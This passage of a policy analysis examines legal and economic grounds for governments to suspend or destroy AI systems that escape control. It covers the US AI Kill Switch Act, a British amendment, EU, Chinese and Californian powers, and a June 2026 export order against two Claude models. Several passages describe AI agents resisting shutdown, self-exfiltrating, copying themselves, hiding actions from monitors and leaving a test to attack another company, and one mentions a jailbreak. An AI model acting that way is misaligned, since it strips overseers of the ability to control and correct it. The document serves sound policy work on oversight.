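If officials suspended systems whenever the probability was exactly at the 0.4% threshold, 249 of every 250 suspensions would be needless. Each would be worth ordering on its own, but the people carrying them out would learn that alarms are nearly always false. Operators would start asking for more proof, and companies would comply more slowly.

K should include the cost of that slowness. Suppose that each false alarm makes the response to a later, real emergency one percentage point less effective, and that such an emergency has an even chance of happening. The expected cost is half of 1% of $500 billion, or $2.5 billion, which is more than the suspension itself costs. Including it raises the threshold for suspension from 0.4% to about 1.4%. An alarm at 4.5% still justifies suspension, but a series of alarms between 0.4% and 1.4%, each of which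 seemed to justify a cheap pause, no longer does.

Officials can respond to weak alarms with closer monitoring instead of ignoring them. When they do suspend a system, they can limit the damage by keeping the suspension short, compensating customers for losses, and telling operators afterwards what the investigators found. People may also tolerate a suspension more readily if they know how long it will last.

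### Precaution as a reason to act, and as a reason to hold back

Many people apply the precautionary principle to such decisions instead of weighing expected costs. Its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, finds weak versions like this one quite sensible, since they only stop governments from using a lack of proof as an excuse for inaction.

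*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a stronger case for early action on AI. It argues that people may have only one chance to get AI right, whereas a slower danger such as climate change allows some trial and error. It adds that control over a superior intelligence may be impossible to recover once lost, so waiting for conclusive evidence could mean waiting too long. The article concludes that states already have a duty to address the threat under the human right to life.

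That is a good argument for regulating AI development, as the article proposes, because a legislature can amend a regulation that turns out to be too strict. It is a much weaker argument for destroying infrastructure on an unconfirmed alarm, which could kill people who depend on it and who also have a right to life. Sunstein's objection to stronger forms of the principle applies here, because a rule against risking irreversible harm forbids both acting and not acting when either could cause it.

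Precaution can also be a reason for restraint. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) requires precautionary measures to be proportional, consistent with similar measures, based on an examination of costs and benefits, and open to review as evidence improves. It accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response but warns that a ban is not always proportional. The Commission also cites a World Trade Organization rule on food safety and animal and plant health, which lets a country adopt a provisional measure when the evidence is insufficient but requires it to seek better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. According to the Commission, how long a measure remains provisional depends on the progress of knowledge, not on a fixed date.

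These rules are for food, health and the environment, but they fit suspension well. They hardly fit destruction, because what was destroyed cannot be restored if a review finds that the measure was a mistake. Someone who favours early action could fairly reply that food regulators usually have months for a review, and that food does not copy itself in the meantime, as an AI system might. That justifies a fast suspension, but it justifies immediate destruction only where suspension would fail.

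EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains that authorities may in some cases require a producer to prove the absence of danger, though not as a general rule. After a suspension, it seems fair to put much of the burden of proof on the developer, which has the records and the engineers. But if a model can recognise tests, its developer may never be able to prove that it is safe, so a suspension that lasts until then could amount to a permanent ban. It is more workable to require the developer to explain the specific behaviour that led to the suspension.

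A government could also use an alarm as a pretext to hold back a foreign AI company. Gollier and Treich warn in *Precautionary principle* that people can misuse the principle for demagogy or protectionism. Requiring a review would limit the damage, since a false pretext becomes harder to maintain over time.

Some philosophers would also consider the interests of the AI system itself. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) discusses a version of the principle that requires measures to minimise suffering in any AI with a significant probability of sentience. If deletion might harm such a system, that harm belongs in K. But the paper notes that the principle requires only policies that impose relatively small burdens. Keeping a secure copy of the weights may well qualify, but leaving a dangerous system running does not.

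The paper also raises a problem for any rule with a threshold. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot be confident which side of the threshold a case is on. This is a serious difficulty for destruction. If advisers can say only that p is between 2% and 40%, it could be above or below the 10% threshold. But the whole range is above the threshold for suspension, even if that threshold is 1.4%. Officials can therefore be quite sure that they should suspend the system while having almost no idea whether they should destroy it.

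### When destruction achieves nothing

A worse threat strengthens the case for destruction only while destruction can still make a difference. Gruetzemacher first sorts incidents by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and reserves emergency response for the first group. If nothing people do could restore control, e is close to zero, and so is p × e × L, however large the loss. Destroying data centres would then harm more people without preventing the catastrophe.

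"Close to zero" is more accurate than zero, because Gruetzemacher accepts that the impossible cases would vary in severity. A shutdown might delay the system or save some lives even if people never regained control. Those benefits would still have to outweigh the harm the shutdown causes.

Officials will rarely know whether control is recoverable. Suppose that destruction would prevent 60% of the loss if it is and nothing if it is not. With an even chance of each, destruction is justified only if the probability of a real threat exceeds 20%, compared with 10% when control is certain to be recoverable. If the chance that control is recoverable is below 10%, destruction is not justified even when the threat is certain. Officials should demand evidence that control is gone, just as they would for the threat itself, because that belief can be mistaken and a hostile system would have good reason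 to encourage it.

Gruetzemacher then separates accidental from adversarial incidents and divides the adversarial ones by how capable the system is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. The last column below shows how the decision rule applies to these four cases.

| Adversarial case | Capability | Entrenchment | What destruction could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance rogue, which resists shutdown but poses no serious containment problem | Low | Low | Little that suspension would not |
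| Self-exfiltration window | High | Low | A great deal, but only for a short time |
| Swarm of self-copying agents on cloud and household devices | Low to moderate | High | Little, unless it reaches nearly all the devices |
| Entrenched rogue AI that has prepared countermeasures | High | High | Uncertain, and possibly nothing |

Destruction is therefore useful in far fewer cases than its place at the top of the escalation ladder suggests. It makes most sense against a capable system that nobody can suspend but that is still confined to a few known places. It is seldom needed after an accident, because disconnecting the systems is often enough. In what Gruetzemacher calls slow capture, people lose control over years as they come to depend on AI and forget how to manage without it. Destroying the machines would remove what they depend on without restoring the skills they have lost.

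His third level matches the response to the severity of the incident. Class 0 places no significant restrictions on critical infrastructure, Class 1 includes shutting down networks and groups of data centres, and Class 2 extends to the emergency shutdown of power and production. He proposes that the damage needed to trigger each class should be roughly as large as the damage the class would cause. That is a sensible minimum, but it leaves out p, the chance that the threat is real, and e, the share of the loss that the measure would prevent. A threat of $40 billion would pass this test for a measure costing $30 billion. But if p were 46% and e were 60%, the measure would save only about $11 billion on average.

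For Class 2, Gruetzemacher separately requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real, and the rule shows why. If a shutdown cost $250 billion and would prevent 60% of a $500 billion loss, it would be justified only if p exceeded 83%. If it cost $300 billion or more, even certainty would not justify it. He admits that officials are unlikely to reach such confidence quickly, so he suggests keeping Class 2 as a last resort.

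Gruetzemacher wants security engineers to find and remove, before any alarm, the conditions that would make it impossible to regain control, so that regaining it would be very costly but still possible. For example, he proposes that robots should need regular authorisation from equipment that people control, enforced in hardware so that no software can override it. He also proposes that large power stations should keep a physical shutdown that nobody can disable through a computer network.

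## Legal powers to order a shutdown

A government needs legal authority to shut down a suspect AI system if the developer won't agree to stop it. Congress has passed no law for this purpose, so American officials would have to use laws meant for sanctions, wartime production, telephone lines or power shortages, or persuade a judge to order the shutdown. Some of these laws apply to foreign customers or network cables, but none clearly lets an official order an American company to stop running its own model.

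### Existing American powers

Export controls keep sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge from foreign buyers. They are one of the quickest powers available, because the Commerce Department can tell a company by letter that a particular item now needs a licence. The government used an export-control order in June 2026, when two Claude models went offline. The order shut the models down for everyone only because Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from the rest. A developer that could separate them would block only the foreign users, and a dangerous agent working for an American customer would keep running.

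The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. Once the president declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad, the government can block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. This power would suit action against a foreign company's AI agent running on rented American servers. It is poorly suited to an American model that escapes control in an American data centre, though government lawyers might point to foreign customers or copies abroad. The act also exempts informational materials, and a developer could argue that a chatbot's answers qualify for that exemption.

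Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. It allows the president to make companies put government contracts first, and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. These powers are mainly for getting things produced. An official might try to stop a suspect AI system by allocating its data centre's chips to an urgent defence task, but a judge could well regard that as a pretext.

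Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to a network kill switch. When the president proclaims a war or a threat of war, the government can close or take over facilities for wire communication, but it must compensate the owners. Congress added wire facilities in January 1942, with telephone and telegraph lines in mind. In a lesser emergency, such as a public disaster, the power covers only radio. Since data centres mostly communicate by cable, an official who wanted to cut one off would have to claim a threat of war. That claim might be reasonable if a foreign government had sent the agent, but it would be hard to justify if the agent belonged to a commercial firm and was stealing money. The power also covers only communications, so the computers could keep running after they were cut off.

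Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act is the obvious candidate for ordering a shutdown by cutting off electricity. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes it as giving the Energy Department broad discretion to require almost any temporary change in how the electricity system operates. But the actions the section lists all make electricity flow: temporary connections and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity. A government lawyer could argue that a power over delivery includes a power to halt it, but a utility would reasonably want a court's opinion before complying.

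The department's recent orders have also kept power flowing. *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, recounts how in May 2025 the department stopped a Michigan utility from retiring its J.H. Campbell power plant. By July 2026 the department had extended the 90-day order four times and issued similar orders for coal plants in four other states, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026). The article's authors had filed a brief in a pending court challenge, arguing that the department has no power over long-term decisions about a state's energy supply. If the court agrees, a novel order against a data centre will be harder to defend.

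### Why officials could not cut the power in time

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an out-of-control AI system fast enough. Heatmap News explains that the rules for the grid were not designed for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial customer, or for software in one building that could endanger people thousands of miles away. A utility can commonly disconnect a customer at once if faulty wiring might start a fire, but a data centre that hosts a rogue agent may have no wiring faults or unpaid bills.

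In an extreme emergency, people may shut down an AI system before settling whether the law allows it. In a lesser one, a utility manager has to consider the risk that the alarm is false and the data centre's customers sue. This legal doubt can delay a disconnection by hours, even if a court would eventually have approved it. A law that protected companies from liability when they obeyed an emergency order in good faith would remove much of that delay without giving officials any new power over AI.

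If no company acts voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic way to force a shutdown, and cutting power from the grid a weak fallback at best. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if the applicant shows that waiting for a hearing would cause irreparable harm. The order usually expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. In 2011 a federal judge in Connecticut issued one against Coreflood, a criminal program that had infected a large number of computers. The order let the government replace the servers that controlled the program and send it a command to stop.

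Criminals ran Coreflood, however, and the government knew which laws they were breaking. With a suspect AI system, officials may not know whether anyone has broken a law, because computer-crime statutes mostly cover what people do on purpose. Officials would also have to persuade a judge overnight, and their evidence might put the chance of a real threat at 46%, as in the earlier example.

A lawsuit over harm already done comes too late to prevent that harm. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. If he wins, developers may be quicker to stop their own systems in the next emergency.

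### Asking instead of ordering

Officials can also ask a company to stop. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research after their models found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

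A government will probably start by asking the company to shut the system down, because a request needs no statute and can reach a chief executive in minutes. But a request gives a court no order to review, and it doesn't oblige the company to preserve evidence or tell customers why their service has stopped. A company may also find it hard to refuse an agency that buys its products or regulates its business. And if the company is convinced that its system is safe, a government without the legal power to order a shutdown can do little but argue.

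### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require large developers to keep a working kill switch and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. The company would carry out any order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the government would get no switch of its own and no direct access to the company's servers.

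#### Which companies and systems it covers

The sponsor's text of the bill, dated ten days before its introduction, covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts companies that operate or offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Secretary would update these definitions by rule every year.

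The revenue test excludes some developers that might well cause an emergency. The bill would not cover a new company with a powerful model and few sales, and it probably would not cover one that gives its weights away. It would also exclude the mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case, whose agent broke into hospitals and utilities, unless the firm earned $500 million from the agent. The bill could cover the developer that licensed the model to the firm, but that developer had no way to stop the agent. In time, the bill might lead developers to insist on a remote stop in every licence, because they would have to be able to shut their technology down.

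The bill may also not cover a model that a company keeps for internal use, because the company does not offer it to anyone. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach involved a model OpenAI had not released. If Congress wants the bill to cover the kind of incident that prompted it, Congress should apply the cost threshold to any model a company runs, whether or not the company offers that model to customers.

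#### The four triggers

The Secretary can issue an emergency order after determining that one of four kinds of incident has occurred:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
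- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The text gives four examples of a loss-of-control scenario. An AI system might disobey instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, change its own safety restrictions without permission, subvert a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gain unauthorised access to its own weights.

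These triggers vary widely in seriousness. An agent booking a hotel might satisfy the third by hiding a failed step from a monitoring program. The first does not specify who must commit the sabotage, so it could cover an employee who refuses to shut the system down. This breadth lets the Secretary act before anyone has died, but it leaves most of the decision to the Secretary's judgement.

None of the four counts if it happens during red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or other structured testing. This exclusion makes sense because developers deliberately try to make models resist shutdown in these tests, and they would test less if provoking bad behaviour exposed them to a federal order.

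The Hugging Face breach shows the difficulty, because the agents began inside a structured test but left it to attack another company. OpenAI could argue that they were still working on the test, while the government could argue that the test ended when they left its environment. A clause ending the exclusion when a system acts on computers outside the test would resolve this dispute and still protect ordinary red-teaming.

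#### An incident must already have occurred

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because an order requires a determination that an incident has occurred, and a credible risk of one is not enough. The text mentions credible risk only where it tells the Secretary to consider requiring companies to have graduated measures ready for it.

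This makes little difference when an attack is plainly visible, and early signs of trouble, such as an agent changing its own restrictions, already count as incidents. The difficulty arises when the facts are uncertain. If the chance of a real threat is only 46%, a careful lawyer might advise the Secretary not to "determine" that something has happened when it probably has not. Yet in the earlier example, suspension was worth its cost at any probability above about 0.4%. At 46%, it would cost $1 billion and prevent an average loss of $115 billion. The bill would therefore make officials wait for a level of certainty much better suited to a lasting shutdown than to a brief suspension.

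The Frontier Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could then issue an order before any harm occurred, though "catastrophic" is a much higher bar than some of the incidents in Lieu's bill. Officials would have to predict a catastrophe, which may be harder than establishing what an agent has already done.

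#### What the Secretary can order

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom has a veto. The Secretary could order the company to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down entirely. The text lists these only as examples, so other measures are possible.

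Under the bill, an emergency order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, but the text does not mention the harm that the shutdown itself would do. If a hospital depends on the model to flag urgent scans, an order could be proportionate to a serious incident and still cause more deaths than it prevents. The bill already requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules on shutdown capability. It should require the same for emergency orders, and add health and energy officials to the consultation.

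A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating records) as soon as practicable. It must also notify users where it can and confirm that it has complied. CISA would then check compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review. The duty to preserve the weights is one of the bill's best features, because it lets the company reverse even a full shutdown if the alarm was false.

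#### Appeals, duration and penalties

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. If the order came at noon on a Monday and the company used its full 48 hours, the Secretary could refuse without giving reasons by not replying through the following Monday.

Keeping the order in force makes sense, since a company could otherwise run a dangerous system for another five days by filing a petition. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't require it to wait for the Secretary first, and the court could presumably suspend the order while it considers the case. Only the company has these rights, so a hospital or bank that lost the service would have to rely on the developer to appeal.

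The bill sets no end date for an order and does not require the Secretary to review it. The Secretary must report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. A suspension could therefore outlast the evidence for it unless the company won in court or the Secretary chose to lift it. An end date alone would not be enough, because the Energy Department kept renewing an order for the Campbell power plant that was meant to last 90 days. Renewal should require new evidence and the agreement of someone other than the official who issued the first order.

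Under the bill, the Secretary could fine companies up to $2 million a day for breaking its rules and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The higher fine would ruin a company that earned $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company that earned $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could treat it as a cost of staying open. The Attorney General could also seek a court order, which would be a stronger threat to such a company.

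Another provision could weaken the duty to keep a working switch. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. This is sensible for a paperwork error but less so for a kill switch that fails during an emergency, which the company would have a month to repair without penalty. Regular drills would find such defects earlier, but the bill does not expressly require any.

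#### Objections and current status

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Thierer doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He also fears that companies would meet the federal standard and then stop competing on safety.

The July incident supports his first point. Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access before anyone had connected them to OpenAI, so Homeland Security would not have known which company to send an order to. The bill's reporting rule would not have helped much, because it gives a company 15 days after learning of an incident to report it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so it could have waited until 4 August to report. But agents can remain dangerous for weeks, and officials might need to act against a company that knows about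 the problem and refuses to stop. Thierer's second point is a reason to revise the standard regularly, but a weak reason to have none, since the least careful developers may now be below any reasonable minimum.

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that legislators have not made clear who decides, what a kill switch would turn off, or when using one is justified. The bill specifies who decides, but its answers to the other two questions are so broad that much would depend on the Secretary in office. The next section considers how a government might abuse such a power.

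By 19 October, twelve other members of the U.S. House of Representatives, two of them Republicans, had joined Lieu as sponsors. The bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, he will have to introduce it again. The bill's prospects may be better then, because Democrats will control the House and Lieu will be one of their leaders. But even if both chambers passed it, it might not become law, because President Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

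### The British amendment

In the UK Parliament, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, which would let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre, or an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys. The amendment has supporters from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru.

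The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that something had compromised an important network or information system, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. This standard is easier to meet on incomplete evidence than a determination that an incident has occurred. The risk would have to be grave, such as a risk of large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life, but the harm would not need to have happened yet. The power would apply whether or not the AI system was acting autonomously, so the Secretary of State would not first have to settle whether the case was misuse or loss of control.

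Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it. Sobel's amendment is more practical on this point than the American bill. It would require data centres to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure channel open to the Secretary of State and hold regular exercises. Before restarting, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. Failure to meet these requirements would be a criminal offence.

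It also has stronger safeguards. The Secretary of State would have to explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. If the government enforced the rules by closing premises or turning systems off itself, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation. Because the government might have to pay for a mistake, officials would have a reason to consider the harm a false alarm could cause.

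The amendment's main weakness is that it applies to data centres in Britain, while many models used there run abroad. The Secretary of State could close every British data centre without stopping a model that serves British users from Ireland or Virginia. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June 2026. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already allows emergency regulations against a threat of serious damage to human welfare, so a minister could argue that Britain does not need the amendment. However, those regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them, and they cannot put a shutdown switch in place if nobody built one beforehand.

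### European and Chinese powers

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained these enforcement powers in August 2026.

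The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The act requires only that a restriction, withdrawal or recall be necessary and appropriate, which leaves the Commission wide discretion over its most drastic measures. The Commission may, but need not, begin with a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments.

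The act is a product-safety law, and its procedures suit a model with a persistent fault better than an agent that is already spreading. It also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The research model behind most of the July incident might therefore have been outside the Commission's reach, even if it had attacked a European company. For models already on the market, the act's fine is based on turnover, which makes it a more credible threat to a very large company than the American bill's fixed daily amount. A company with $50 billion in turnover could be fined $1.5 billion.

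In 2025 China's government added AI safety to the national emergency response plan, alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. Such a plan mainly sets out which bodies respond and who leads them, and does not by itself give officials the power to stop a particular model.

China's Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities temporarily restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security incident, if the State Council, the country's cabinet, orders or approves it. Section 706 of the Communications Act gives an American president a similar power only in war or under a threat of war. The Chinese government could act quickly because it also has close control over the main telecommunications companies. But the restriction would disconnect everyone in the area, and a company or hospital that thought the alarm was false would have little prospect of challenging it in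 time. A Chinese official who wanted a narrower measure would probably use the government's influence over the developer, much as an American official would begin with a request.

### California

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required the largest AI developers to build a kill switch. He returned to the issue on 18 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, whether the law should require a kill switch for frontier models, with independent organisations regularly checking that it works. The order does not give anyone the power to shut a model down.

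The recommendations, published on 18 November, go further. They would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to develop verified procedures for carrying one out, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters reports that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. This gives the developer, which knows the system better, the first chance to act. It could also cause delay if the company kept asking for more time instead of agreeing or refusing, so a statute should treat failure to give an answer by a short deadline as a refusal.

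The recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours and require companies to report more kinds of incidents. Current California law covers only incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A shutdown power is of little use to officials who have not heard about the incident, so the shorter deadline may matter as much as the power itself, although 48 hours is still slow when a system is copying itself.

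A single state's shutdown order could have wide reach, because 32 of the 50 leading private AI companies are in California, by the State of California's count. An order to a company's headquarters can stop a model in every building where the company runs it, whereas an order to a utility affects only the buildings that utility supplies. This reach is also a reason for caution, because a Californian official could switch off a model that hospitals in Ohio depend on, and people in Ohio do not vote for that official.

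Congress may also limit what states can do. As introduced, the Frontier Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people better than the federal one, but the revised text had not appeared by late November. California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign any that pass.

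### The proposals and powers compared

| Power | Trigger | Decider | Measures | Safeguards | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, United States | One of four kinds of incident has occurred outside structured testing | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Anything from suspending one account to shutting the system down | Proportionality, preserved weights, 48-hour petition and court review, but no end date | In a House committee |
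| Amendment NC12, Britain | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has helped compromise a network and that this poses a catastrophic risk | Secretary of State | Shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in it | Report to Parliament within seven days; the High Court can cancel enforcement measures or award compensation | Proposed; the Commons had not considered it by 3 June |
| AI Act, European Union | The measure is necessary and appropriate | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | Optional dialogue with the provider; review by the EU's courts | In force |
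| Cybersecurity Law, China | A major security incident | State Council | Restriction of network communications in an area | The measure must be temporary | In force |
| November recommendations, California | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | State officials | Immediate shutdown | The company gets the first chance to act | No bill yet |

### A short stop on weaker evidence

Most of these proposals apply the same standard of evidence to every measure, from suspending a single account to closing a data centre. A better statute would require less evidence when the measure is brief and reversible. For example, an official might be able to suspend a system for 72 hours if there were reasonable grounds to suspect a loss of control. A judge would have to approve any extension, based on evidence that the threat was probably real. Deleting the weights or destroying hardware would require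 a separate decision and a much higher standard of evidence.

If officials needed only a suspicion to issue the short order, they might use it too freely, suspending a system whenever a newspaper ran an alarming story or a company annoyed the government. Parliament or Congress could discourage this by requiring compensation for customers after a false alarm and publication of the evidence once it is safe. A limit on repeated orders against the same system would also help, since ten consecutive 72-hour orders would suspend it for a month.

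A judge can help only if one is available. Courts already keep a judge on call for urgent search warrants, and a few of those judges could receive security clearances and some training in how AI systems run. They should know enough to ask whether two alarms come from the same log, but they would not need to become engineers.

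## The American order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the American Commerce Department issued an emergency order barring Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two leading AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within five hours Anthropic had switched both off for every customer. The government feared that people would misuse the models to attack computer systems. Neither side suggested that a model had escaped its operators' control. We can therefore learn a lot from the case about what happens when officials order a shutdown on disputed evidence, but little about how they would recognise a loss of control.

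### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was open to the public and had much stronger safeguards. Its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block hacking-related requests and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was meant for trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme that month, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

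On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), the National Security Agency looked at Amazon's findings, and officials felt they had proof. They urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but made no commitment.

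News reports often mention that Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice. That figure comes from unnamed sources close to the company, one of whom told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and set the deadline. An official said talks had begun hours earlier. Both could be true if the earlier calls were requests and the 1 p.m. call was an ultimatum. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that the written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. but didn't mention the 90 minutes. The directive took effect immediately. The models were offline by about 10 p.m., about nine hours after the reported 1 p.m. call and less than five after the directive arrived.

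The letter required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any destination worldwide or to any foreign person anywhere, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Officials could have foreseen the worldwide shutdown by asking how the company would comply.

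### How dangerous was the bypass?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. The letter warned that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Freifeld of Reuters. The news site Semafor reported a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. But *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that it was unclear what evidence supported the suspicion, and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

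Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

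Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but outsiders with the report could check it because the other models were publicly available. A more serious problem is that a few easy examples do not show everything a technique can do. The danger would have been real if the same prompts had worked on well-defended software, where weaker models fail. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global's (2026) account of his remarks includes no technical details.

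In the decision rule used earlier, this is mostly a dispute about e, the share of the loss that a measure would prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that there was a 20% chance of criminals using the bypass to cause $10 billion of damage. If only Fable could help them, withdrawing it might prevent 60% of the damage, or $1.2 billion on average. If they could do nearly all of it with another model, withdrawal might prevent 2%, or $40 million. A $500 million outage would be well worth it in the first case but a serious mistake in the second. So one of the first things officials needed to know was whether other public models could do the same things. Testers could probably have given them a first answer within a day.

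### A private letter with worldwide reach

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which is private and applies to one company. Such letters are common in the chip trade, where they usually restrict sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the method is familiar but the breadth of this order is unprecedented.

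Lutnick cited two powers. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for using the second power. But that rule concerns countries such as China and Russia, and the order also covered people with no link to them or to military intelligence, such as a Canadian accountant.

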